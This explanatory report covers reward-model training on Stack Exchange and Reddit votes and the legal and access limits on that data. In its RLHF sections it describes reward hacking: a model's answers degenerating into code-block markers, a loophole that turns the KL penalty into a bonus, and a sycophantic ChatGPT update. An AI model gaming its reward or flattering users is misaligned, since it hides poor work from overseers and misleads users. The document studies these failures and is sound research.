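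## What language models learn when trained against vote-based rewards

A reward model's accuracy measures how well it scores existing responses. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes new responses, some unlike any that voters saw, so accuracy only partly predicts how good the resulting language model will be. In one 2023 experiment on Stack Exchange data, training against a reward model with 62% accuracy produced a better language model than training against one with 70% accuracy.

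### StackLLaMA

Hugging Face released StackLLaMA in April 2023 to show how a small team could do RLHF with public data. Beeching, Belkada and colleagues describe it in *Llama-se-rl-peft* as a version of Meta's LLaMA that answers questions on programming, mathematics, physics and other Stack Exchange subjects. Hugging Face calculated that ordinary training of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model would need at least 70 gigabytes of memory. The team instead froze the original weights and trained small added layers, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

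The training had three stages. The language model first spent a few thousand steps learning to predict the text of Stack Exchange questions and answers, so that it would already be competent at the task. The team then trained a reward model on 100,000 pairs of answers, using each pair once. In the last stage, an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) trained the language model to raise its reward, minus a KL penalty for moving away from its state after the first stage:

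$$R = r - \beta \cdot \text{KL}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives a good indication of the reward model's accuracy, because it followed Hugging Face's implementation with the same number of pairs. Its reward model chose the answer with more votes 70% of the time, compared with 59.6% for always choosing the longer answer.

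*StackLlama*, Hugging Face's guide to the project, reports that the reward suddenly jumped in some training runs, and the model's answers turned out to be mostly the three-backtick marker that opens a block of code. Stack Exchange answers with code usually rank higher than answers without it, and the reward model had learned this preference. The preference is reasonable on a programming site, but the reward model rewarded the marker even when no code followed. The developers saw this fairly rarely and expected the KL penalty to prevent it in general.

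A model can also exploit the penalty. KL divergence is never negative, but training software estimates it by comparing the probabilities that the current and original models give to each generated token. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that some text-generation settings can make this estimate negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus. One setting allows only the few most likely tokens at each step. If the model spreads its probability more thinly, those tokens are still chosen, but each has a lower probability than it had originally, which can push the estimate below zero.

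If the chosen tokens each have a probability of 0.1 under the current model and 0.3 under the original, each contributes ln(0.1/0.3), or about −1.1, to the estimate. Over 100 tokens with β at 0.04, the bonus is 4.4 points. In the Stack Exchange run by Singhal and colleagues, PPO raised the reward by only 0.89 points in total. This loophole is unrelated to votes, and developers can close it by sampling from the model's full distribution.

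### How much of the gain was length

Singhal and colleagues started from Hugging Face's supervised Stack Exchange model and measured what PPO changed. They ran the same procedure on two other datasets for comparison: 19,600 elicited labels on WebGPT's answers, and 40,000 pairs from RLCD, a method that prompts a language model to write a good response and a bad one.

They sorted answers into groups by length, each 20 tokens wide, and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. If *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b* and Δ*R_b* is the change in its average reward, the gain that length doesn't explain is:

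$$\text{NRG} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\,\Delta R_b}{\sum_b n_b}$$

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

For Stack Exchange, the target length *L* was 250 tokens. A 250-token answer gets a reward of 1 and a 125-token answer gets 0.5, regardless of content. A third option was to skip PPO and pick the longest of eight answers from the supervised model.

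| | Stack Exchange votes | WebGPT elicited labels | RLCD machine-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 203 | 100 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 257 | 230 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 53% | 2% | 27% |
| Wins over supervised model: learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins over supervised model: length-only reward | 59% | 56% | 64% |
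| Wins over supervised model: longest of eight | 57% | 48% | 52% |

Longer answers accounted for about 47% of the reward gain on Stack Exchange, compared with 98% on WebGPT. A second run with a stronger KL penalty gave a similar figure for Stack Exchange, 56.5%. Length gains under optimization are therefore not specific to votes, and in this experiment they accounted for more of the reward gain with WebGPT's elicited labels. This doesn't show that votes are the better source, because the Stack Exchange model had five times as much training data and its answers were already close to the maximum length, so they had little room to grow.

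By win rate, though, the learned reward did no better on Stack Exchange than the length formula, or even than picking the longest of eight answers. With 500 test questions, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The judge was AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 automated annotators built on OpenAI's models, and Singhal and colleagues caution that it may itself favour long answers. The reward model had learned something besides length, but we can't tell from this test whether people would have valued it.

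### Changing the pairs instead of the penalty

Singhal and colleagues first tried to keep answers from growing longer by changing PPO. On Stack Exchange, a stronger KL penalty and a rescaled reward hardly shortened the answers (to 250 and 249 tokens) and lowered their quality as measured by AlpacaFarm. Subtracting from the reward for length, or leaving long answers out of the updates, stopped the reward from rising at all.

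Changing the training pairs worked better. In one version, the researchers discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one, however much the two differed in length. In another, they added pairs in which a low-scoring answer to the right question beats a high-scoring answer to a different question. In a third, they kept only the half or so of the pairs on which an earlier reward model had been least confident.

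| Stack Exchange reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Length after PPO | Wins over standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.0% | 0.55 | 257 | – |
| Balanced by length | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| With mismatched answers added | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |

The length-balanced reward model agreed with voters less often than the standard one, but the language model trained on it wrote much shorter answers and beat the language model trained on the standard one 57% of the time. Some of the lost accuracy was probably never useful for training. If the test votes lean towards longer answers, a reward model that ignores length will score lower on them. Developers who choose reward models by their accuracy on held-out votes would have rejected the one that produced the better language model.

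Balancing didn't work on every dataset. On WebGPT it reduced accuracy to 52.6%, barely above guessing. On RLCD the correlation with length stayed at 0.62, and the language model got worse. Stack Exchange votes evidently contain enough other information for a reward model to learn from them without relying on length.

Length bias arises partly because some pairs are easier to learn than others. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence in each training pair and found it close to zero for most of them. When the model was confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred. A fairly small set of easy pairs can therefore bias the reward towards length far more than the modest lean in the whole dataset would suggest. WorldPM's early length bias, which faded over millions of pairs, fits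 this account.

### Scoring named qualities

A different remedy is to limit what the reward model can learn. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, had a language model rate each response from 1 to 10 on 13 named qualities, such as factuality, relevance and detail. They added length as a fourteenth feature because it helped on SHP. The preference pairs served only to set a weight, λ, for each feature:

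$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\left(\sum_{c} \lambda_c \big[r_c(y_1) - r_c(y_2)\big]\right)$$

Here *r_c* is the rating for feature *c*. This is still a Bradley-Terry model, but with 14 adjustable numbers instead of billions. It can learn to reward a code marker or a pet phrase only if that marker or phrase also distorts the ratings the language model supplies.

Go and colleagues compared this design with a standard reward model on 20,000 pairs each from SHP and HH-RLHF. The standard model and one version of the design both used Flan-T5-XL, while another version got its ratings from GPT-3.5.

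To test heavy optimization, they used an existing reward model as the "gold" standard to label the training pairs. They trained each design on those labels, used it to pick the best of up to 256 responses, and checked whether the gold score kept rising along with the score used for selection. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two scores rose together at every step. In a separate test of quality, they used reward models to pick the best of 16 responses and had Anthropic's Claude 2 compare each pick with a random response from the same batch.

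| Reward model | Correlation with gold score, SHP | Correlation with gold score, HH-RLHF | Wins over a random response, SHP | Wins over a random response, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.06 | 0.67 | 56.4% | 58.8% |
| Named qualities, Flan-T5 ratings | 0.93 | 0.93 | 58.0% | 74.2% |
| Named qualities, GPT-3.5 ratings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 67.2% | 81.0% |

On SHP, the standard model's score almost completely stopped tracking the gold score, while scores based on the same language model's ratings of named qualities stayed close to it. Go and colleagues tested the GPT-3.5 version with no more than 16 responses to save computation, so its figures are less impressive than they look.

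The standard model's failure more likely came from a mismatch in the text than from noisy votes. The gold model supplied the training labels in this test, so herding and unequal exposure could not have directly reversed any of them. SHP's comments are all written by people, while the responses to be ranked came from a small language model, so the reward model was scoring a kind of writing it had not been trained on. HH-RLHF's responses are machine-written, which would explain why the standard model did better there. The two halves of the test also used different gold models, which may account for some of the gap.

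Choosing among 256 responses is not an extreme amount of optimization. The KL divergence of best-of-N selection is

$$\text{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which comes to 1.8 for 16 responses and 4.5 for 256. Hugging Face recommends keeping the divergence between 0 and 10 during reinforcement learning. The two methods use up divergence differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a reward model that breaks down by 4.5 leaves little margin.

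The win rates, which come from models trained on the real votes and labels, differ much less between the two sources. With the same base model and equal numbers of pairs, the standard reward models won 56.4% of comparisons on SHP and 58.8% on HH-RLHF, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. This is close to a matched comparison of votes and elicited labels, although each model was tested on prompts from its own dataset.

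The new design's advantage nearly vanished on SHP when Flan-T5 supplied the ratings. There may have been few good candidates, since even the reference model, which was trained on far more data, including SHP, won only 61.9% of the time there. Its counterpart on HH-RLHF won 82.9%. The evidence for splitting quality into many features is also weaker than it appears in the table. On HH-RLHF, a single helpfulness rating was enough to win 70.7% of comparisons, so most of the improvement came from using a general language model's ratings. Adding the other 13 features brought about 3.5 points more.

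### Training on the pairs directly

DPO, the method behind ComPO, has no separate reward model to exploit, but models trained with it can still learn superficial patterns in the pairs. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on a mixture of SHP, HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written and rated by volunteers. Without supervised training first, the models trained with DPO gave much longer responses, rambled and invented whole conversations. Because the three datasets were mixed, the results can't show whether votes contributed to this.

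The paper's own method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable. It measures how much more probable training has made a response, *r* = ln(*p_θ*/*p_ref*), relative to a baseline *z₀* that estimates how far the model as a whole has moved. With equal weight on both kinds of response, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if desirable} \\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if undesirable} \end{cases}$$

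KTO matched or beat DPO at every model size in these tests. Without supervised training, it still kept responses at about the same length. In the first comparison, however, none of the preference methods improved much on supervised training alone for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

KTO seems well suited to votes, since a vote is a reaction to one response. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead made their examples by splitting pairs, labeling every preferred response desirable and every other one undesirable. They call this assumption naive, and it fits SHP poorly because even the losing comments there have more upvotes than downvotes from other users. The comment about raspberry stains, with a score of 166, would be labeled undesirable.

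One suggestion for data that come as ratings is to use a score threshold. A single threshold on raw votes would favour comments in busy threads, which is the problem that pairing solves. Using a separate threshold for each thread would avoid some of this.

KTO may be less affected than DPO by labels that chance has reversed. DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the model gets most wrong. As β times the gap in implied reward goes from 0 to −5, a pair's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.99. KTO's weight on a desirable response falls from 0.25 to 0.007 as the response drops the same distance below the baseline. A joke that won through a lucky early upvote could therefore have little influence on KTO training if its implied reward is very low. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the same could happen to an unusual answer that deserved to win. KTO offers less protection against errors that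 follow a pattern, because the model can learn the pattern, and the implied rewards of those responses are then no longer far below the baseline.

Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 newsletter, argues that changing the dataset usually affects results more than changing the algorithm. In one exception, switching from DPO to KTO on UltraFeedback, a dataset that doesn't use votes, raised a model's score on school math problems from 40.0% to 53.5%.

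### Which failures come from votes

Growth in length and over-optimization also occur with elicited labels, so replacing votes isn't enough to avoid them. Lambert writes that "optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it." One of his examples is a sycophantic update to ChatGPT in 2025. Expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

The source of the labels affects what the failure looks like. A model trained on Stack Exchange votes may fill its answers with code markers, while one trained on other labels may overuse emojis or exclamation marks. If the breakdown on SHP comes from training on human-written text, it would also affect elicited labels on such text.

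Adding mismatched answers may also help only with vote data. It improved the final language model on Stack Exchange but not on WebGPT (49% against standard PPO) or RLCD (44%). All three datasets pair responses to the same prompt, so the lack of off-topic examples can't fully explain why it helped only on Stack Exchange.

Most of these experiments used models that were small and answers that were short by current standards, and by 2025 even WorldPM's developers did not rely on votes alone. When a program checks the answers instead of a reward model, an empty code block gets no reward. But according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the training loop is otherwise the same, and developers still have to decide how far to let the model drift from its starting point.

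## Licences, access rules and the supply of new votes

Anyone can still download SHP, but rebuilding it from current Reddit threads now requires Reddit's permission. Stack Exchange still publishes its votes and puts users' posts under an open licence, but Stack Overflow, its largest site, now gets only a few percent of the questions it got in 2022.

### The terms behind SHP

In its March 2023 licence note for SHP, Stanford says that it scraped Reddit under the terms of Reddit's API, which programs use to request posts and scores. It had no agreement with Reddit and did not contact the company. Under those terms, users own their comments, and anyone using the API gets a licence to copy and display them. Reddit can revoke this licence, and the holder can't transfer it or extend it to others. People who download SHP are in a weak position because Stanford could not pass Reddit's permission on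 to them.

Stanford also pointed to common practice, noting that Facebook's researchers had released ELI5, a 2019 dataset scraped from Reddit, without a licence, and that the Pushshift archive regularly published copies of all of Reddit.

Reddit had changed its terms by July 2023, when Stanford updated the note for SHP-2. The new terms gave no right to train a machine-learning model on comments without the express permission of the rightsholders, who are generally the users. Stanford said it had collected its Reddit data under an earlier version of the terms, and that the legality of training on public data varies by country. Since the old licence was revocable, it is unclear how much protection it still gives.

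### Getting data from Reddit since 2023

Reddit cut off Pushshift in May 2023 and later allowed only approved subreddit moderators to use it. Copies of the older archives still circulate, and they cover most of the period SHP draws on. But an archive contains each score as it stood when someone copied it, so which of two comments scored higher can depend on the archive.

In July 2023 Reddit also began charging heavy users $0.24 per 1,000 API requests. The price alone would not have prevented the collection of SHP, which needed about 18,000 searches for similar posts and up to 135,000 requests for comments across 18 subreddits. At that rate, the requests would have cost less than $40.

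Permission is the bigger obstacle. According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) against several companies it accuses of scraping, API users need Reddit's authorisation and must accept limits on how they use and keep the data. They also need an agreement to train AI models on the data or use it commercially. Academics can apply to the Reddit for Researchers programme, but those who get access may still be unable to publish a dataset like SHP.

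Reddit has also restricted crawlers, the programs that copy web pages for search engines and archives. *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 1 July 2024 Reddit changed its robots.txt file, which sets out the pages crawlers may fetch, to exclude all crawlers. Three days later, a consultancy used a Google testing tool and found that Reddit was giving Google a different file that still allowed indexing. Reddit had promised to let the Internet Archive continue crawling, but reportedly cut it off in August 2025.

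Google and OpenAI pay for access to Reddit under 2024 deals worth $60 million and $70 million a year, according to TechSpot's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping website content without consent*. Reddit can sell access to comments it doesn't own because its user agreement gives it a perpetual, irrevocable licence that it may extend to others. Stanford got the scores and posting times in its SHP dataset through Reddit's API, so a company with licensed API access could presumably make the same kind of preference pairs from new threads.

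### Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, and part of its evidence seems to be research on votes. O'Brien (2025), in *Reddit sues Anthropic for allegedly sneaking user comments to train Claude AI*, reports that the suit cites a 2021 paper, co-authored by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that identified useful subreddits. This is almost certainly the paper in which Askell, Amodei and colleagues made preference pairs from Reddit comments and listed the subreddits they believed had the best data. According to TechSpot, Reddit alleges that Anthropic has trained Claude on Reddit data since at least December 2021, the month the paper came out.

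Reddit also accuses Anthropic of making a false statement. MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot* reports that in July 2024 an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had put Reddit on a block list. Reddit says its logs show more than 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots in the following months.

The suit makes five claims under California law: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, interference with Reddit's servers, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. Reddit wants damages, a share of Anthropic's profits and an order for Anthropic to stop using Reddit's data. According to PPC Land's *Reddit files lawsuit against Anthropic over unauthorized Claude AI training*, Reddit also wants Anthropic to end commercial use of technology derived from Reddit content, which could include Claude.

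Anthropic disputes the claims and moved the case to a federal court. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that Reddit is presenting a copyright case as a contract case because it doesn't own its users' posts. If the court had agreed, federal copyright law would have overridden the state claims. Anthropic could also have relied on fair use, which is a defence to copyright claims but not to breach of contract claims.

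In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson rejected this argument and sent the case back to the state court. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, explains that in her view each claim involves something more than copying, such as breaking limits on access or interfering with privacy promises to users. She also wrote in her order that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic. But she was deciding only where the case would be heard, and her statement rests on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits as of late September 2026.

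Contract law could matter more than copyright to people who collect votes. US copyright law protects the wording of a comment but not facts such as its score, so a dataset containing only comment IDs, scores and posting times would raise few copyright problems. Collecting it with a bot could still break Reddit's user agreement, which bans scraping without the company's written consent.

### The lawsuit against Perplexity and three scraping companies

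In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity, whose AI search engine answers questions from live web results, and three companies that sell scraping services: SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit alleges that the three took its users' text from Google's search results by evading SearchGuard, a Google system that blocks automated searches, and that Perplexity was a customer. The complaint's figures for results pages scraped this way add up to about 3.1 billion in 13 days of July 2025.

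Reddit's main claims rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted work. In its request to dismiss the case, Perplexity (2026) denied scraping or bypassing anything and argued that users own the posts and that SearchGuard belongs to Google. Reddit also claims rights in the way it arranges users' posts. Perplexity argues that these arrangements aren't creative enough for copyright because Reddit simply ranks replies by upvotes and downvotes.

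Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the DMCA claims proceed on 31 July 2026. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he held that a system can control access even if it lets people read the same pages freely. He dismissed the claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because copyright law overrides them. Judge Thompson had reached the opposite conclusion about both kinds of claim in the Anthropic case. One difference is that Anthropic allegedly took data from Reddit itself, in breach of Reddit's user agreement, while these companies allegedly took it from Google. The July ruling means only that Reddit's allegations, if proved, would support the surviving claims.

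SerpApi responded in August with antitrust counterclaims, alleging that the separate robots.txt file for Google illegally excludes everyone else. According to Rijo, SerpApi argues that Reddit's purpose must have been commercial because it locked out other crawlers six months before Google deployed SearchGuard. As of early September 2026, the court had not ruled on the merits of either side's claims. Perplexity gave up trying to have the law firm Proskauer Rose defend it after Reddit objected that the firm used to represent Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

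Search results are a poor source of preference pairs because each pair needs the full text of two replies, their scores and their posting times. But the same reasoning could apply to a researcher who gets past a bot check to collect public threads.

### What Stack Exchange's licence requires

Stack Exchange users publish their posts under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA. It lets anyone copy and adapt the text, even commercially, if they credit the author and release any adaptation under the same terms. Posts from before April 2011 are under version 2.5, those from then until May 2018 are under 3.0, and newer ones are under 4.0. Stanford lists the Stack Exchange part of SHP-2 under version 4.0 only, although the example it gives dates from 2017 and is therefore under 3.0.

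Crediting authors in a dataset is fairly easy. SHP-2 includes a link to each Stack Exchange question and answer, along with the authors' usernames and profiles. Republishing the text without these fields would probably break the licence. The share-alike term also requires any published dataset of edited or reformatted answers to use a compatible licence.

It is unsettled how the licence applies to a trained model. In 2023 Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told *Wired* that AI companies breach the licence because they can't credit everyone whose answers they trained on. The counterargument is that the licence's conditions apply only when copyright law requires permission. If training is fair use, developers don't have to credit the authors or share the model.

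A reward model seems unlikely to count as an adaptation, since it only outputs a score. A language model that repeats an answer almost word for word is a more obvious problem.

### The data dump and the commercial deals

For years Stack Exchange published its questions, answers and votes every three months through the Internet Archive. In June 2023 users noticed that the latest release was missing. The company had paused the releases over concern that AI developers were using the data without giving anything back, and resumed them after protests.

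In July 2024 Stack Exchange moved its data downloads to its own site. Users now have to log in and confirm that their project doesn't include training a large language model. Many objected that CC BY-SA allows such training, and some posted copies elsewhere. The company replied that the licence on the posts had not changed. The condition probably also covers reward models intended for RLHF, since they usually start as language models and developers use them to train other language models.

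Stack Overflow has sold AI companies access to its content, announcing deals with Google in February 2024 and with OpenAI that May. After the OpenAI deal, some users tried to delete or deface their best answers. Moderators restored the text and suspended some of the accounts. The company relied on its terms, under which users can't withdraw the licence they have given. Such protests could damage preference data, because a copy made before moderators restored the text would pair a protest message with votes for the original answer.

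### What happens to deleted posts

When Reddit users delete a post or comment, Reddit notifies its licensees through its Compliance API, according to PPC Land. SHP has no similar way to track deletions. Stanford left out comments from accounts that no longer existed when it collected the data, but anything users have deleted since then remains in downloaded copies. Some of it may be sensitive, because SHP includes the subreddits askdocs and legaladvice, where people describe illnesses and legal trouble. According to Loeb & Loeb, Judge Engelmayer gave weight to this concern, finding that the option to delete helps people discuss such subjects candidly.

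Stack Exchange's data dump leaves out deleted posts. But the Creative Commons licence doesn't end when an author deletes an answer, so anyone with an earlier copy can keep using it. Under version 4.0 of the licence, an author can ask anyone who republishes their work to remove the author's name.

Deletion also changes which preference pairs a researcher can make. Moderators and users are more likely to delete bad answers than good ones, so a later dump contains fewer obviously bad answers from a given period than an earlier dump does. A reward model trained on the later dump therefore gets fewer examples of answers that voters rejected.

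### Which datasets researchers can still build

| Data | Existing version | New or extended version |
|---|---|---|
| SHP and the Reddit part of SHP-2 | public | needs Reddit's permission |
| Stack Exchange part of SHP-2 | public | possible from the data dump, subject to its conditions |
| *StackExchange Paired* | public | possible from the data dump, subject to its conditions |
| Askell and colleagues' pairs | private | Stack Exchange part possible from the dump; Reddit part needs permission |

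Stack Exchange is therefore the only practical source of new votes for most outside researchers. Its dump includes exact posting times, so researchers can apply SHP's timing rule. It also includes the day of each vote, which Reddit has never published.

### Fewer questions and fewer new pairs

Stack Overflow users asked about 110,000 questions in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Stack Exchange's public query tool, which leaves out deleted questions, shows about 25,000 for December 2024 and fewer than 4,000 for December 2025.

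ChatGPT seems to have caused part of the early decline. In a 2024 study, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where it was less useful at the time. They estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to these sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. They found no significant change in the quality of new posts, as measured by votes, so votes from those months may be about as useful as earlier ones. But the study ends well before the steepest part of the decline, and the questions people still ask may be more unusual.

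Askell and colleagues had 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange. If every new question produced one pair, Stack Overflow would have needed about four and a half years to supply that many at its November 2022 rate of new questions, and would need about 120 years at 4,000 questions a month. In practice, many new questions produce no pair because they get fewer than two answers or too few votes to rank one answer above another.

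People still vote on old answers, and those votes can help a newer answer overtake an outdated one. But if nobody has asked about a new programming tool, votes can't show which explanation of it people prefer. New votes have also come from a broader group since Stack Overflow introduced free votes in late 2025, so a change in which answers score highest may reflect different voters rather than changed preferences.

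### AI-written posts and automated accounts

Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers within days of the chatbot's release, because they were often wrong but looked convincing. In May 2023 the company told moderators to stop removing posts merely because they suspected AI had written them, arguing that this penalised innocent users. Many moderators went on strike from June to August, partly over this instruction. AI-written answers are hard to identify reliably, so a researcher can't just filter them out of a newer dataset.

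Votes on AI-written answers are still human judgments. Pairs that include these answers could even be useful, since reward models mostly score machine-written text, and the model that Rosset and colleagues trained only on votes scored such text very inaccurately.

Because of its timing rule, SHP never labels the first reply in a thread as preferred. People who post chatbot answers will often reply first, since a chatbot can write an answer in seconds. If many first replies are machine-written, a reward model trained on recent threads could learn to score that style lower, even where voters preferred it.

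Reddit voters upvote AI comments they take for human. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on changemyview, one of SHP's largest subreddits. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some in the voice of an invented trauma counsellor or abuse survivor, and earned over 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's running total for votes on a user's contributions. That is roughly six points per comment, well above SHP's minimum score of 2. The researchers told the moderators only afterwards, so voters had no way of knowing the comments came from AI accounts. Reddit banned the accounts and called the experiment unethical.

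Automated voting would do more damage, because the votes would no longer record what people prefer. If language models control the accounts, a reward model could learn the preferences of other AI systems. Neither site publishes who cast each vote, so outside researchers can't remove automated votes or estimate how common they are.

A simple precaution is to use only replies posted before December 2022. SHP comes close to this, because all its posts date from before 2023. On Stack Exchange, researchers can apply the same limit to votes. These limits exclude every answer about software released since then, and every later vote that might have corrected an old mistake.
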